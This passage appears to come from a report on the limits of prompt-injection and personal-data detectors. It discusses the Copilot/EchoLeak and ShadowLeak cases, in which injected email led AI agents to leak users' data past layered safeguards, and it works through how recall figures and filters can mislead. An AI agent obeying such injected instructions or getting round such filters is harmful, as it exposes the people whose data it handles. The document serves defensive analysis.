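The Copilot attack also shows why multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can be dangerous. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one attack in 1,000 if they failed independently. The researchers worked on each safeguard in turn until they had an attack that passed all three, and the calculation greatly underestimates the risk from someone who does that. Copilot also had all three abilities that OWASP advises keeping apart, since it could read outside email,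 open private files and, as it turned out, send data out.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. This flaw and EchoLeak both belong to the broad category of command injection, but that does not mean the earlier fix failed.

A log can be clean because the leak happened somewhere the log does not cover. In ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the transfer might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own devices. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real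 victims. ShadowLeak is also less direct evidence about filters than EchoLeak.

Filters for personal data have also missed some of it in practice, as with the 159 names left in the maths tutoring conversations. The researchers were looking for mistakes when they found these names. Another recipient might have seen the redaction marks throughout the text and assumed the program had caught everything.

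### How a clean result comes to mislead

A clean result gives false assurance when people rely on it more than the detector's recall on their own text justifies. Suppose a company believes its detector catches 99% of injections, but it catches only 70% of those in the company's own traffic. Out of 10,000 injections, the company expects the detector to miss 100, but it misses 3,000. The log shows only a smaller number of flags, which can be mistaken for fewer injections.

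The company's recall figure may be wrong because nobody measured recall, or because somebody measured it on different text. PIGuard's recall, for example, varied widely between benchmarks. The company can get a better estimate by planting known examples in copies of its own documents. If it plants 299 values and the detector finds them all, it can be 95% confident that recall is at least 99% on values like those. To show recall of at least 99.89%, the level needed for nine-value documents, the detector has to find about 2,700 planted values without a miss. The planted values also have to resemble the real ones, including the misspelled names and unusual formats that a tester might not think of.

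Even an accurate recall figure can mislead if the pass label omits what the detector looked for. Suppose a detector finds 99% of email addresses and phone numbers but does not search for names. Its published recall could be 99% while it lets every name through. A result such as "no email addresses or phone numbers found; names not checked" would take little extra code and would make it much harder to mistake a pass for proof that a document contains no personal data.

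A detector may do the most harm by leading a company to drop other safeguards. Suppose an agent receives 100 injections that would each cause damage, and limits on its permissions stop 80 of them. Adding an independent detector with 90% recall cuts the number that succeed from 20 to 2. If the company then lifts the limits because it trusts the detector, 10 succeed. If the detector's recall on this traffic is really 60%, 40 succeed, twice as many as with the limits alone.

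Using the system more freely can have the same effect. The number of leaked values is proportional to the volume of text times the miss rate, so a detector with 90% recall leaves a company no better off if employees respond by pasting in ten times as much customer data. At 50% recall, pasting in twice as much cancels the benefit. Human reviewers may also read less carefully if they know that software has already checked the text, and people tend to miss rare targets anyway. The makers' documents and incident reports do not show how often companies relax other protections in these ways, so the size of the effect is unknown.

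### What an imperfect filter still prevents

If a company keeps its other protections, even an imperfect filter can greatly reduce exposure. In 10,000 documents with nine values each, a detector with 99% recall misses 900 of the 90,000 values, spread over about 865 documents. Without the detector, all 10,000 documents would go out with all nine values in them. HHS also accepts some remaining risk, saying that even properly de-identified data carries a very small chance of identification.

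OWASP recommends filtering for a similar reason. A filter makes an injection less likely to work, particularly one that relies on an explicit instruction, so an attacker needs more attempts and rate limits become more useful. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 tries would take about a week at one a minute. Against Munirathinam's regexes, with the 2.2% chance of passing assumed earlier, an attacker would need about 45 tries on average, which would take about 45 minutes at the same rate. That is a modest delay, and an attacker could avoid it by testing wordings privately.

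How much a filter helps also depends on the kind of harm. Each card number it removes is one fewer for a thief to use, so the damage falls roughly in proportion to the detector's recall. But one missed name can link a patient to everything in a medical record, including a diagnosis the detector never looked for. For that kind of harm, the relevant figure at 99% recall is closer to the 8.6% of documents that leak than to the 1% of values the detector misses.
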